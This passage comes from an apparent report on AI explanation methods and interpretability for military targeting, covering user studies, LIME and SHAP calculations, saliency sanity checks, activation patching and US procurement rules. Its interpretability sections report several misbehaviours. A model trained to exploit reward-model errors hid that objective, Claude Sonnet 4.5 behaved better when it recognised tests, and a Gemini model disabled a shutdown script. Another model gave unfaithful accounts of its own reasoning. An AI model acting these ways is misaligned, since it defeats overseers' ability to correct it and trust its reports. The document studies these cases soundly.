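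The experiments varied widely, so an average effect near zero could include some explanations that help and others that harm. Most experiments also measured overall accuracy, which doesn't account for how serious each error is. A human reviewer who slightly lowers overall accuracy but catches one disastrous error might still be worth having.

### Bad explanations or untrained people

Supporters of explanations can reply that these experiments used poor explanations, unsuitable tasks or untrained people. The evidence for the first objection is weak. Bansal and colleagues tested explanations written or selected by a person, and a version that also argued for the second most likely answer when the AI was unsure. The second version made people more sceptical at the right moments, but neither improved accuracy significantly over showing the AI's confidence.

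The choice of task matters more. Judging a beer review takes no special knowledge, and a highlighted word gives the reader little to check. But in the truck example, the saliency map can lead the analyst to the pipes, which settle the question. An explanation may help most when it makes the AI's answer easier to verify, though neither Bansal and colleagues nor the meta-analysis tested this directly.

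The best support for the reply concerns training. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the meta-analysis and found that participants rarely had a chance to learn. The typical experiment was a single session with a median of 30 trials, no practice, and no feedback on whether answers were right. Only ten of the papers included conditions with such feedback.

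People who received explanations without feedback did worse than the better of the person and the AI working alone (g = −0.31). Those who received both tended to do better than that benchmark (g = 0.30), but the plausible range ran from −0.18 to 0.48, so the true effect could be zero or negative. No study varied feedback within one experiment, so the studies that gave it may have differed from the rest in other ways. The difference persisted, though, when Berger and colleagues accounted for the other factors in the meta-analysis one at a time.

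In Bansal and colleagues' experiment, participants learned after each review whether they had been right. They outperformed both the AI and people working alone, as Berger and colleagues would expect. But people who saw only confidence scores did as well as those who saw explanations, so feedback did not give explanations any advantage in this experiment. The after-action review fits the training argument better, since a structured way of learning from explanations made a large difference. Professional status alone may not be enough, since the type of participant had no significant effect in the meta-analysis, whose participants ranged from doctors to online workers.

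Feedback is also hard to get in war. An analyst who rejects a mark may never find out what the vehicle was, and one who accepts it may find out only after a strike. Armed forces could provide feedback in exercises, using images whose contents they already know. If the training argument is right, some of the money for new explanation methods might do more good if spent on these exercises. But the lessons would apply only while the classifier and its surroundings stayed roughly the same.

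### Explanations in fluent prose

Language models can write fluent explanations, which carry a different risk from heat maps. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies that found these explanations cause over-reliance, because users tend to believe a plausible account without checking its facts or logic. The paper proposed giving people a supporting explanation only when their trust was low. The researchers expected this to stop people from dismissing good advice without making them accept much more bad advice.

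*Show me the evidence* (2026) examines people who checked factual claims with an AI's help and could consult both its explanations and the underlying evidence. Those who trusted the AI more followed its advice more often and used its explanations somewhat more, but trust accounted for only about 7 per cent of the variation in how often people used explanations. People with less trust turned to the evidence. One participant wrote, "I didn't trust it so had to check what it claimed". Some also treated faulty logic in an explanation as a warning.

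This is a correlation, so it does not establish that lowering people's trust would make them check more. It does suggest that a system that recommends a target should give the analyst the source images and database entries to check as well as a paragraph of reasons, because a well-written paragraph may only sound right.

### West Point cadets

Most of these experiments used students or online workers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from nine countries. The paper describes the result as the first direct experimental evidence on over-reliance on automation in a military population.

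Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice, which they were told came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random. Nobody received an explanation, so the experiment only tested reliance on the advice.

In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 per cent of the time, against 9.0 per cent for the public. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for the public, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores and knowledge of AI. Kahn and colleagues think military education may be the reason, but say they can't prove it. The groups also took the test at different times, the public in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become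 common.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44 to 45 per cent of rounds, but that figure is doubtful. They say they counted only rounds in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, and they report 516 of these for the cadets. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine conditions included AI advice, so the 236 cadets should have received AI advice in only about 524 of these easier rounds (236 × 5 × 4/9), whether or not it contradicted them. The 516 therefore probably include many rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet who was already right and had no reason to switch.

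The cadets could perform quite differently in combat. In the experiment, their reward was a bonus worth 0.1 per cent of their course marks, and a wrong answer harmed nobody. They worked alone for about 12 minutes, with no commander waiting for an answer and no earlier hours of alerts to tire them.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when told that the adviser had been extensively tested and trained, and in 4.6 per cent when told that its testing was unfinished. The description made hardly any difference to members of the public. The researchers had randomised the advice, so the description did not indicate how accurate it was. In military service, a summary of honest test results could help operators judge a system's accuracy, and a supplier could provide one without explaining how the model works.

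## Tests of whether explanations are true to the model

Bansal and colleagues' experiment with hand-picked phrases showed that user studies can't establish that an explanation is faithful. Researchers have to test this by comparing the explanation with the model itself. They also have to specify what the explanation is meant to show, because the most popular methods show less than their users tend to assume.

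### What LIME and Shapley values calculate

LIME and SHAP both work by hiding parts of an input and recording how the output changes. Suppose a researcher divides the photograph of the truck into three parts (the long load, the row of axles and the dirt track underneath) and blanks them out in every combination. The classifier gives each altered picture a probability of showing a launcher. These scores are invented:

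| Parts left visible | Launcher score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.05 |
| Load | 0.35 |
| Axles | 0.15 |
| Track | 0.05 |
| Load and axles | 0.85 |
| Load and track | 0.43 |
| Axles and track | 0.15 |
| All three | 0.93 |

LIME approximates the classifier, f, with the simple model, g, that makes this sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]² + Ω(g)

Here z is an altered picture, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the picture gets less like the original. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which keeps the explanation short. With only three parts it can be left out. If the weight halves with each part hidden, the best straight-line fit is:

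g = −0.16 + 0.62 × load + 0.37 × axles + 0.05 × track

Each part counts as 1 if visible and 0 if hidden. The load gets most of the credit, which is reasonable. But g gives the original picture a probability of 0.88 instead of 0.93, and gives the picture with everything hidden an impossible probability of −0.16. The load and the axles matter much more together than separately, which a linear formula can't represent.

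The credit each part gets also depends on the choice of weights. If each hidden part cuts the weight to a tenth, the load's credit rises to 0.74 and the axles' to 0.46, although the classifier is the same. A real photograph has far more parts, so LIME tries only a random sample of combinations. *Why Should I Trust You?* presents LIME's explanations as interpretable and faithful near the input, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies uncertainty in fitting them that users should not overlook.

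SHAP's rule for dividing the credit is the Shapley value. The credit for part i is:

Σ [|S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

S is any set of parts that leaves out part i, |S| is the number of parts in it, n is the total number of parts and v(S) is the score when only S is visible. Imagine revealing the parts one at a time in every possible order. The formula gives the average amount by which the score rises when part i appears. For the load:

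1/3 × (0.35 − 0.05) + 1/6 × (0.85 − 0.15) + 1/6 × (0.43 − 0.05) + 1/3 × (0.93 − 0.15) = 0.54

The same calculation gives the axles 0.30 and the track 0.04. The three credits add up to 0.88, the difference between 0.93 for the full picture and 0.05 for the blank one. According to *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026), only this attribution method has that property along with three others: parts with identical effects get equal credit, parts with no effect get none, and the credits for the sum of two models are the sums of their separate credits.

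That uniqueness is attractive, but the exact values take a lot of computation. The number of combinations doubles with each part, so 20 parts need more than a million scores. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) points out that SHAP's general-purpose version therefore approximates the values by assuming that features are independent and the model is linear. The independence assumption fails in photographs of trucks, for example, where long loads and extra axles usually appear together.

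Shapley values also depend on what replaces a hidden feature. SHAP normally fills in values from other examples and averages the results. For a model that adds up weighted features, a feature's credit is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. If a classifier gives load length a weight of 0.05 per metre, the length of a truck's 12-metre load gets a credit of 0.25 at a depot where loads average 7 metres. With the same truck and classifier, it gets zero at a depot where loads average 12 metres.

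The credits still accurately describe how the score changes when parts of the image are hidden. But LIME and SHAP in their general forms use only the scores. A network that recognises cylinders and another that measures any long dark shape could produce the same eight scores, and would then get identical explanations. This might not matter to an analyst, because the explanation leads to the load, where the pipes are visible, but it should matter to a test engineer, because the two networks will disagree about a truck carrying dark planks.

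### Saliency maps from a scrambled network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether saliency maps depend on the model at all. They replaced the weights of Inception v3, a network trained to recognise objects in photographs, with random numbers, working back from the output one block at a time until all the weights were random. At each stage they drew the map for the same picture of a junco, a small bird, and compared it with the trained network's map.

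The plain gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly, passed this test, as did Grad-CAM. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed because its maps stayed the same however much of the network the researchers had scrambled. A combination of guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM also failed.

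With integrated gradients, the outline of the bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers, but the pattern of pixels counting for and against the label bore no relation to the original almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. A statistic could detect this change, but a person looking at the map might well have missed it.

Adebayo and colleagues also trained a network on pictures with shuffled labels, so it could only memorise the labels. It got more than 95 per cent of the training pictures right but did no better than chance on new ones. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten zero, as though the network had learned what a zero looks like. Adebayo and colleagues observe that if a map stays the same after somebody assigns diagnoses to CT scans at random, it can't have explained anything about the link between scan and diagnosis.

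They traced the problem partly to how the maps are calculated. Integrated gradients multiplies the network's sensitivity to each pixel by the difference between that pixel and a blank image, so the shapes in the picture carry over into the map whatever the network does. Some of the maps also looked strikingly like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model.

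An analyst who sees the outline of a truck light up in a saliency map could easily take it as a sign that the classifier examined the truck. The DARPA XAI programme's experiments lacked plausible but false explanations, which maps from a network with scrambled weights could have supplied. "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" came out in October 2018, while the teams were running their first evaluations, so only the later evaluations could have used such maps.

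Other researchers soon adopted the checks. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) describes a modification that removes much of the leftover outline, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the checks to a newer kind of image network. But *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) explains that passing is only a minimum requirement. A map can change when the weights change and still highlight the wrong part of the picture. LIME and SHAP would probably pass easily, because scrambling the weights would change the scores they are built from, but they still could not tell cylinders from planks.

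### Activation patching

A standard kind of causal intervention is activation patching, of which the ROME team's causal tracing is one form. For the truck classifier, it would go like this:

1. Choose two pictures that differ in one respect and get different scores, such as the truck with pipes (0.93) and the same truck with a flat load (0.13).
2. Run the network on the picture with pipes and save its activations.
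3. Run it on the picture with the flat load, but replace one group of activations with the saved values and let the later layers compute as usual.
4. Measure how much of the difference between the two scores comes back.

The usual measure is:

recovery = (patched score − flat-load score) ÷ (pipes score − flat-load score)

Suppose a researcher predicts that the "launcher" label depends on the group that responds to long cylinders. If patching that group raises the score to 0.73, the recovery is 0.60 ÷ 0.80, or 75 per cent, which supports the prediction. If patching a group that responds to axles raises the score only to 0.17, the recovery is 5 per cent. The remaining influence must come from elsewhere, or from several groups acting together.

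The result holds only for this pair of pictures. The axles might matter a lot in a comparison with a picture of an empty road, because they help distinguish a truck from no truck.

Networks can also compensate for damage. For example, a unit A might output 1 when there is a cylinder, and a later unit B might output 1 only if there is a cylinder and A is off. The score is A + B. Switching off A in the picture with pipes changes nothing, because B takes over, so a researcher might conclude that A is irrelevant. But patching A's output from that picture into the one with the flat load raises the score from 0 to 1, which shows that A is sufficient. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) lists this kind of self-repair among the obstacles to reverse-engineering a model, because it prevents researchers from getting clean information from causal interventions.

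### How far causal methods have come with language models

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic researchers led by Jack Lindsey rebuilt much of Claude 3.5 Haiku's computation from human-readable features. They then drew attribution graphs, which show which features influenced which others in producing a particular output. When the model named the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph ran from Dallas through Texas to Austin. To test this graph, the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, and the model answered Sacramento.

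The researchers reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then captured only a small part of what the model was doing. Reading one graph took a few hours, even for a short prompt. At that rate, an analyst with forty marks to review in a morning would not finish reading the graphs until the following week, and only about ten of them would be useful.

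One of the successes matters directly to operators. When the researchers had the model add 36 and 59, the graph showed two parallel paths, one estimating the sum and the other working out the last digit. But when asked how it got the answer, the model described the school method of carrying the one. This is a harmless example of the unfaithful narratives that DARPA warned about in AI Forge, and nobody could have identified it from the text alone.

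#### A search for a hidden objective

A graph of Dallas and Austin doesn't show whether the same methods would reveal something a model conceals. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) tested this by giving a model an objective it would not normally disclose. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second network that imitates human ratings. The researchers used invented documents to teach their model that reward models make 52 specific mistakes, such as overrating recipes containing chocolate, and trained it to exploit 47 of them. It began to exploit the other five as well, so it had apparently learned a general aim of pleasing the reward model.

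Four teams then looked for the objective without knowing what it was. The three that had the model and a sample of its training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send inputs and read outputs, did not. A ministry that rents a language model through the cloud has much the same access as the fourth team.

The exercise is weaker evidence for interpretability than that result suggests. The successful teams had the model's weights and training data, and each found the answer through the small set of training documents that described the mistakes. The fastest team used sparse autoencoders to find those documents, but Marks and colleagues later showed that a simpler text search could have found them. They also concede that the objective may have been unrealistically easy to find, because the documents stated the relevant facts outright. There would be no such documents to find if a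 model had learned its objective gradually from thousands of unremarkable examples.

Researchers have since released an *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025), so anyone can try other methods on a similar model. In a real audit, however, auditors would have no known answer to check their findings against. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* raises the question of how they could ever know that they had caught everything.

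#### Google DeepMind's results with sparse autoencoders

Marks and colleagues found that sparse autoencoders helped but were not essential. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind got a more discouraging result when they tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including kinds of prompt absent from the detector's training examples. They expected a detector built on a few understandable features to work better on these new kinds of prompt, because it would be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training examples.

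They compared it with a linear probe, which is a weighted sum of a model's activations, with weights learned from labelled examples and no named features. With about 4,000 training prompts, the probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar kinds. A detector using a single autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training prompts. One using about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but distinctly worse on unfamiliar ones, and further training of the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half the gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that simple alternatives could match autoencoders on several related tasks.

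The autoencoders did help Smith and colleagues notice accidental formatting differences between harmful and harmless prompts in their own data, which a test engineer would want to know about. But the best detector provided no explanations, so a company could use it to monitor a model, but it wouldn't help anyone who had to justify a particular decision.

In December 2025 the team announced that it had given up near-complete reverse-engineering as its main goal and would work on problems where it could measure progress. It cited as an example an investigation of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had misbehaved in 0 per cent of Anthropic's alignment tests but had also become much better at recognising tests. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a pattern associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8 per cent. They had derived the pattern from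 a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

The team's other example required no access to the model's internals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a Gemini model that sometimes disabled a script meant to shut it down. The researchers read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about whether finishing its task or allowing the shutdown took priority. When they made the priority explicit in the prompt, the model always complied. Changing the prompt was also a causal intervention, and a military customer could do the same with a rented model.

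Some researchers dislike the change. In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that understanding a machine and improving a measured score are different aims, and that researchers should commit to one. The objection has some merit, because subtracting a pattern from Sonnet's activations revealed misbehaviour without explaining where it came from. But the team had spent much of 2024 improving autoencoders on a technical measure of error and learned little about whether they were useful.

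#### Single neurons again

Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because single neurons seemed unreadable. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), the median neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about what it did. In 2026 several groups concluded that this view of neurons had been too pessimistic. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that explanations built from neurons can be as compact as those built from autoencoder features.

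Nick Cammarata went further in October in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata had helped write *Zoom In*, which made the neuron for cats and cars famous, but now thinks much of the early evidence for tangled neurons was misread. A preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. It found that roughly 90 per cent had one main job, about 7 per cent had two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent were not yet understood. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found only about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable.

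The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to steam engines and to stories about other voyages, and a strict judge might call those separate jobs. Cammarata acknowledges this and offers the figure only as a rough guide.

The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), has firmer tests. Switching off the weakest 92.2 per cent of neuron activations in another Qwen model raised its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. A second model, given written descriptions of the neurons, predicted with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would respond to a passage, but the comparison was with random text, which is presumably easier to distinguish than similar passages.

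In November, Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which looked at both what makes a neuron respond and what it adds to the model's output. One neuron responds to two unrelated inputs, a password-cracking tool called John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" for both. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or fewer of the sampled cases. But making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, so reading one neuron is rarely enough to explain an answer.

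A model can also be hard to explain even when its individual neurons are readable. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test of switching off weak neurons on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9 per cent rise in error. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons a model had to keep fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. A complete explanation of one word of output therefore gets longer as models grow, even if each neuron has a clear description.

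The descriptions also come from texts that researchers chose, so a neuron described as responding to ships could also respond to a rare trigger phrase that appeared in none of those texts. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that the field originally wanted to anticipate problems in unexpected situations. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), however, Shone and Dunlap found that comparing a model's neurons before and after further training helped an auditor find deliberately added behaviours. But the neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

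### Whether the two goals really differ

Explaining outputs to operators and doing alignment research are arguably separate goals. Operators need quick guidance about one output, while alignment researchers need knowledge of a model that holds even where its behaviour has shown no sign of a problem. If the goals are separate, a method can do well at one and badly at the other, and funding one may do little for the other.

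A method's usefulness to operators does not always match how well it explains the model. A saliency map that mostly traces edges fails the sanity checks, but it might direct an analyst to the right part of the picture. The linear probe detected nearly all the harmful prompts, including unfamiliar kinds, but its output included no reasons. An attribution graph of the Dallas question comes closest to what an alignment researcher wants, but most operators would not have time to read it.

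DARPA says in the AI Forge report that it wants operators to have causal claims they can test. On this view, operators and alignment researchers both need an explanation that is faithful to the model, identifies causes and predicts well what the model will do next, even if they need it at different lengths.

The hidden trigger is a good argument for DARPA's position. The analyst never receives a mark for a launcher with the trigger painted on its roof, so there is nothing to explain, and better explanations of individual marks would not help. The analyst is safe only if somebody has examined the network or its training data and found the trigger. So the operator depends on the knowledge that an alignment researcher wants, but doesn't need to have it personally.

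How faithful an explanation needs to be probably depends on whether the operator can check the model's answer. An unfaithful explanation of a clear photograph does limited damage, because the operator can look at the photograph. An analyst can't easily check an answer based on a sonar recording or hundreds of intercepted messages, and has to rely on the explanation being true. Militaries have many tasks of both kinds. The claim that the two goals differ is fairly convincing when answers are easy to check, but much less so when they are hard to check, which is also when mistakes are least likely to be noticed.

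Alignment researchers have also been moving towards studying individual cases. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to fully understand models to work that helps safety now or within about 18 months. The team investigates particular incidents, including cyberattacks by Claude on real systems. These investigations often depend on what the model was "thinking" when it acted, which is close to what a tribunal would want to know about a strike.

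Lindsey gives another reason for urgency: newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. If that continues, a model's own account of its reasoning will become less reliable for everyone, including officers who use Claude to rank targets, and the simple method that explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown may stop working.

Researchers and military operators still differ mostly in which explanations they can get today. Causal methods take hours of work and produce an account for only a quarter of short prompts. Such accounts are valuable to researchers, who can choose which prompts to study, but operators don't have that choice. Until causal methods become much faster, a military that wants explanations for every output will probably get attribution scores or written reasons, even if DARPA would prefer causal accounts.

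### Rudin's alternative

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks people should not use explanations of black boxes to make high-stakes decisions. Her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* argues that a separate explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that agreed with the model on every input could replace it. An explanation that agrees 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case in ten, and the user doesn't know which cases those are. The LIME formula for the truck does not fully match the model even on the eight pictures used to fit it.

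She also objects that saliency maps for different labels can look much the same. The maps for "launcher" and "pipe truck" could both highlight the load.

She proposes building an interpretable model instead, which was also one of DARPA's three strategies. She denies that this usually reduces accuracy, at least for records with meaningful entries, such as a defendant's age and criminal history. Short lists of rules based on such records have predicted reoffending about as well as a proprietary black-box model. Her view contradicts DARPA's 2016 call, which described an "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability. If she is right, the operator, the investigator and the alignment researcher can all read the model itself.

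For images, Rudin's group has built networks that compare parts of a new picture with parts of training pictures. Such a classifier could justify its label by showing the truck's load beside the launch tubes it matched it to, and an analyst would see at once that the load was pipes. But a network still computes the similarity, and it can match two patches for reasons that no person would notice. A test engineer would still have to look inside the part that computes similarity, though not the whole classifier.

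Her advice is practical for a truck classifier, which a ministry can commission from scratch, but much harder to follow for a language model. Google DeepMind reported some progress on inherently interpretable models but no sign that the techniques would become efficient enough for the most capable models. If Cammarata is right about neurons, ordinary language models may already be made of parts that people can understand one at a time, but an officer would still have far too many to examine before approving a strike.

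## What militaries require and reward when they buy AI

By mid-July 2025 the US Department of Defense had signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. Together the contracts could be worth about eleven times what DARPA planned to spend on its explainable AI programme. If the department refused to buy AI without good explanations, it could do more for explanation methods than a research programme, because every supplier would need such methods. American rules mention explanation but set no test that a supplier's explanations must pass.

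### What the American rules require

In February 2020, under Secretary Mark Esper, the department adopted five ethical principles for AI, which should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. Under "traceable", the principle that concerns explanation, the department promised to develop AI so that "relevant personnel possess an appropriate understanding of the technology", and to use methods, data sources and documentation that people can audit. A file showing where the truck classifier's training photographs came from would meet much of this promise, even if the classifier gave no reason for calling the truck a launcher. The department can also decide for itself who is relevant and how much understanding is appropriate.

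The principles carry more weight for weapons because of Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's policy on autonomy in weapon systems. *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required interfaces that trained operators could readily understand, but its design requirements did not include explanation. Its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), added that the technology and data behind a weapon must be suitably transparent, open to audit and "explainable by relevant personnel". Scharre (2023), of the Center for a New American Security think tank, linked the addition to the rise of deep learning and to the ethical principles.

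The phrase "explainable by" makes people responsible for the explanation. An engineer who could describe how a classifier learned and how often it fails might satisfy the clause, even if the classifier itself produced no explanations. On a stricter reading, the engineer would have to explain why the classifier produces its outputs, which is close to what alignment researchers want. The department did not say which reading it meant.

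It was more specific about operators, requiring the interface to show what the operator has to do and what the weapon will do by itself, give feedback on the system's status, and provide clear procedures for switching functions on and off. An interface could meet these requirements without showing the operator why the weapon had selected a particular vehicle.

Many autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. For the second approval, the officials must verify realistic testing, adequate training, an understandable interface and a legal review, among other things. The explainability clause is not on their list, so explainability is covered only by a general check that the AI is consistent with the ethical principles. The officials also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly if it misbehaves, which engineers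 can often do without finding the cause.

An official could, in theory, refuse a weapon because nobody could explain it. But in 2023 the department was still telling two of its offices to draft "concrete, testable requirements" for the principles. There is also little evidence of how the review works in practice. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding by the Congressional Research Service that no weapon was known to have gone through it. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that the department would not comment on the review of any particular weapon.

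Much military AI does not go through this review. Weapons that attack only targets selected by an operator are exempt, as are supervised systems that defend bases and ships against sudden attacks. The deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need. The directive does not cover systems that are not weapons, so it probably would not cover the truck classifier if the classifier only advised intelligence analysts. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which would require a new definition of the term.

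The third text is the Responsible AI toolkit, which the department released in 2023. It is a set of interactive online checklists for officials who run AI programmes, and one stage covers keeping records for traceability. A diligent manager could use the toolkit to ask a supplier for explanations. But it is voluntary, so a supplier that could not provide them would not lose the contract because of it.

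### What remains after the 2026 strategy

The toolkit survived the change of administration in 2025. Breaking Defense noted that the White House's AI Action Plan recommended that the department keep refining it. Six months later, on 9 January 2026, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a strategy with new priorities for buying and using AI (Department of War, 2026). He wrote that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

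Hegseth named two "primary" criteria for buying models. The first is that suppliers can deliver their latest models to the military within 30 days of public release. The second is "model objectivity", which the department's digital and AI office was to define through benchmarks within 90 days. Contracts for AI services also had to permit "any lawful use" within 180 days, by 8 July. Explanation is not a criterion, and the word "interpretable" appears only once, in the description of a deterrence project that is supposed to have "interpretable results".

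According to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026), the strategy does not mention ethical use but does not explicitly rescind the department's preference for human control. It also does not repeal the ethical principles, the directive or the toolkit. But Hegseth ordered the digital and AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy, and created a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive requirements not set by statute. The principles, directive and toolkit are all departmental policy, so the board could probably waive any of them.

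On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security. It ordered an update to Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and a review every year after that, so the clause on explainability may not have survived in its 2023 form. The memorandum requires AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". "Controllable" means that people can monitor a system's operation and results and correct them. "Steerable" means that they can shape its "internal behavior" towards given objectives. Researchers could do that by intervening on a model's activations, but ordinary training also shapes internal behaviour and doesn't require anyone to understand the result.

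Critics in Congress have mostly asked for more testing. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth that he was worried a hurried revision of the directive would shorten testing and lead to friendly fire. He asked how the new directive would prevent friendly fire, including incidents caused by targeting recommendations from decision-support software. None of his six questions was about whether operators would understand a recommendation.

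A Senate defence bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law and require the department to report incidents involving autonomous weapons, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The House version left more to the Pentagon, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* called final passage of the Senate provisions uncertain.

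Rules may have little effect even while they remain in force. In October, Congress's auditors found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). The projects they surveyed included target recognition and a system for seeing through camouflage, where an unexplained mistake could be especially dangerous.

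### What Maven shows its users

Maven began in 2017 as a project to find objects in drone video and grew into a targeting platform with software from Palantir, a data analysis company. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that its interface showed yellow boxes around possible targets and blue boxes around friendly forces and places that must not be struck. Bloomberg also reported that soldiers of the 18th Airborne Corps could correctly identify a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, and far less in snow.

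A box shows the analyst where to look, which is useful when the picture is clear enough to check, but it doesn't explain the label. The finding about snow is probably more valuable to an operator than a heat map would be, because it reveals a whole class of mistakes. Testers can get such a result without access to the weights by running the system on pictures whose contents they already know.

The legal justifications that Claude drafted during the Iran war look more like explanations, but a language model's case for a strike does not show how a separate image classifier picked out the vehicle. The language model may not have received that information. Even if the text states the law and the intelligence correctly, an officer could mistake it for evidence that the classifier was right.

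Officers may also have little time to check the targets AI selects. At a hearing in Washington on 16 September, critics warned that AI could select targets faster than people could authenticate them (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

### What the company contracts buy

The department described the 2025 contracts as a way to speed up its use of advanced AI, including agents for military work. Anthropic said its work would include prototypes tuned on defence data, help in anticipating how adversaries might use AI, and exchanges of technical insight and performance data. Neither description mentions giving the department a model's weights and activations or paying for interpretability research. The full contracts are not public, so they could include either.

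OpenAI's account of a later agreement suggests that suppliers prefer not to hand over their models. In February 2026, OpenAI said the department would use its models only through the cloud, while OpenAI continued to run its own safety systems. In the experiment where teams audited a model with a hidden objective, the team with this kind of access was the only one that failed to find the objective.

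Hegseth's strategy does require suppliers to document their systems, but the purpose is to let other companies connect their products without the original contractor's help. Programme managers must insist on modular designs and enough documentation to make this possible. The supplier of a truck classifier would have to specify the formats of the input images and output labels, but not how the classifier gets from one to the other.

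Renting AI also affects what the buyer learns about it. Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reports that Army officials told auditors some proposed licence fees for AI on the XM-30, a planned fighting vehicle, were around $300,000 per vehicle per year. At that price, a year's licences for five vehicles would cost as much as the largest project allowed in the first cycle of AI Forge. The fee pays for use of the software, and the buyer would presumably have to negotiate separately for the right to study it.

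A programme that gets access to a model's internals may not yet have a regular way to share the contract language with other programmes. GAO, the audit office of Congress, reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, and recommended that the agencies start collecting lessons from such purchases systematically. The agencies agreed.

### The dispute with Anthropic

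The department's demand for "any lawful use" led to an open conflict with Anthropic in February 2026. Anthropic accepted most military uses of Claude but wanted to exclude mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons. The department insisted that a supplier should not decide which lawful missions it could carry out. It did not help that people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means, as Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

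Anthropic could examine Claude's internals as well as its behaviour. If the department had only ordinary customer access, it could test Claude's answers but could not check any claim based on its weights. Independent white-box evidence would have let the two sides argue about whether Claude was reliable enough for a particular weapon, though it would not have settled who had the authority to decide.

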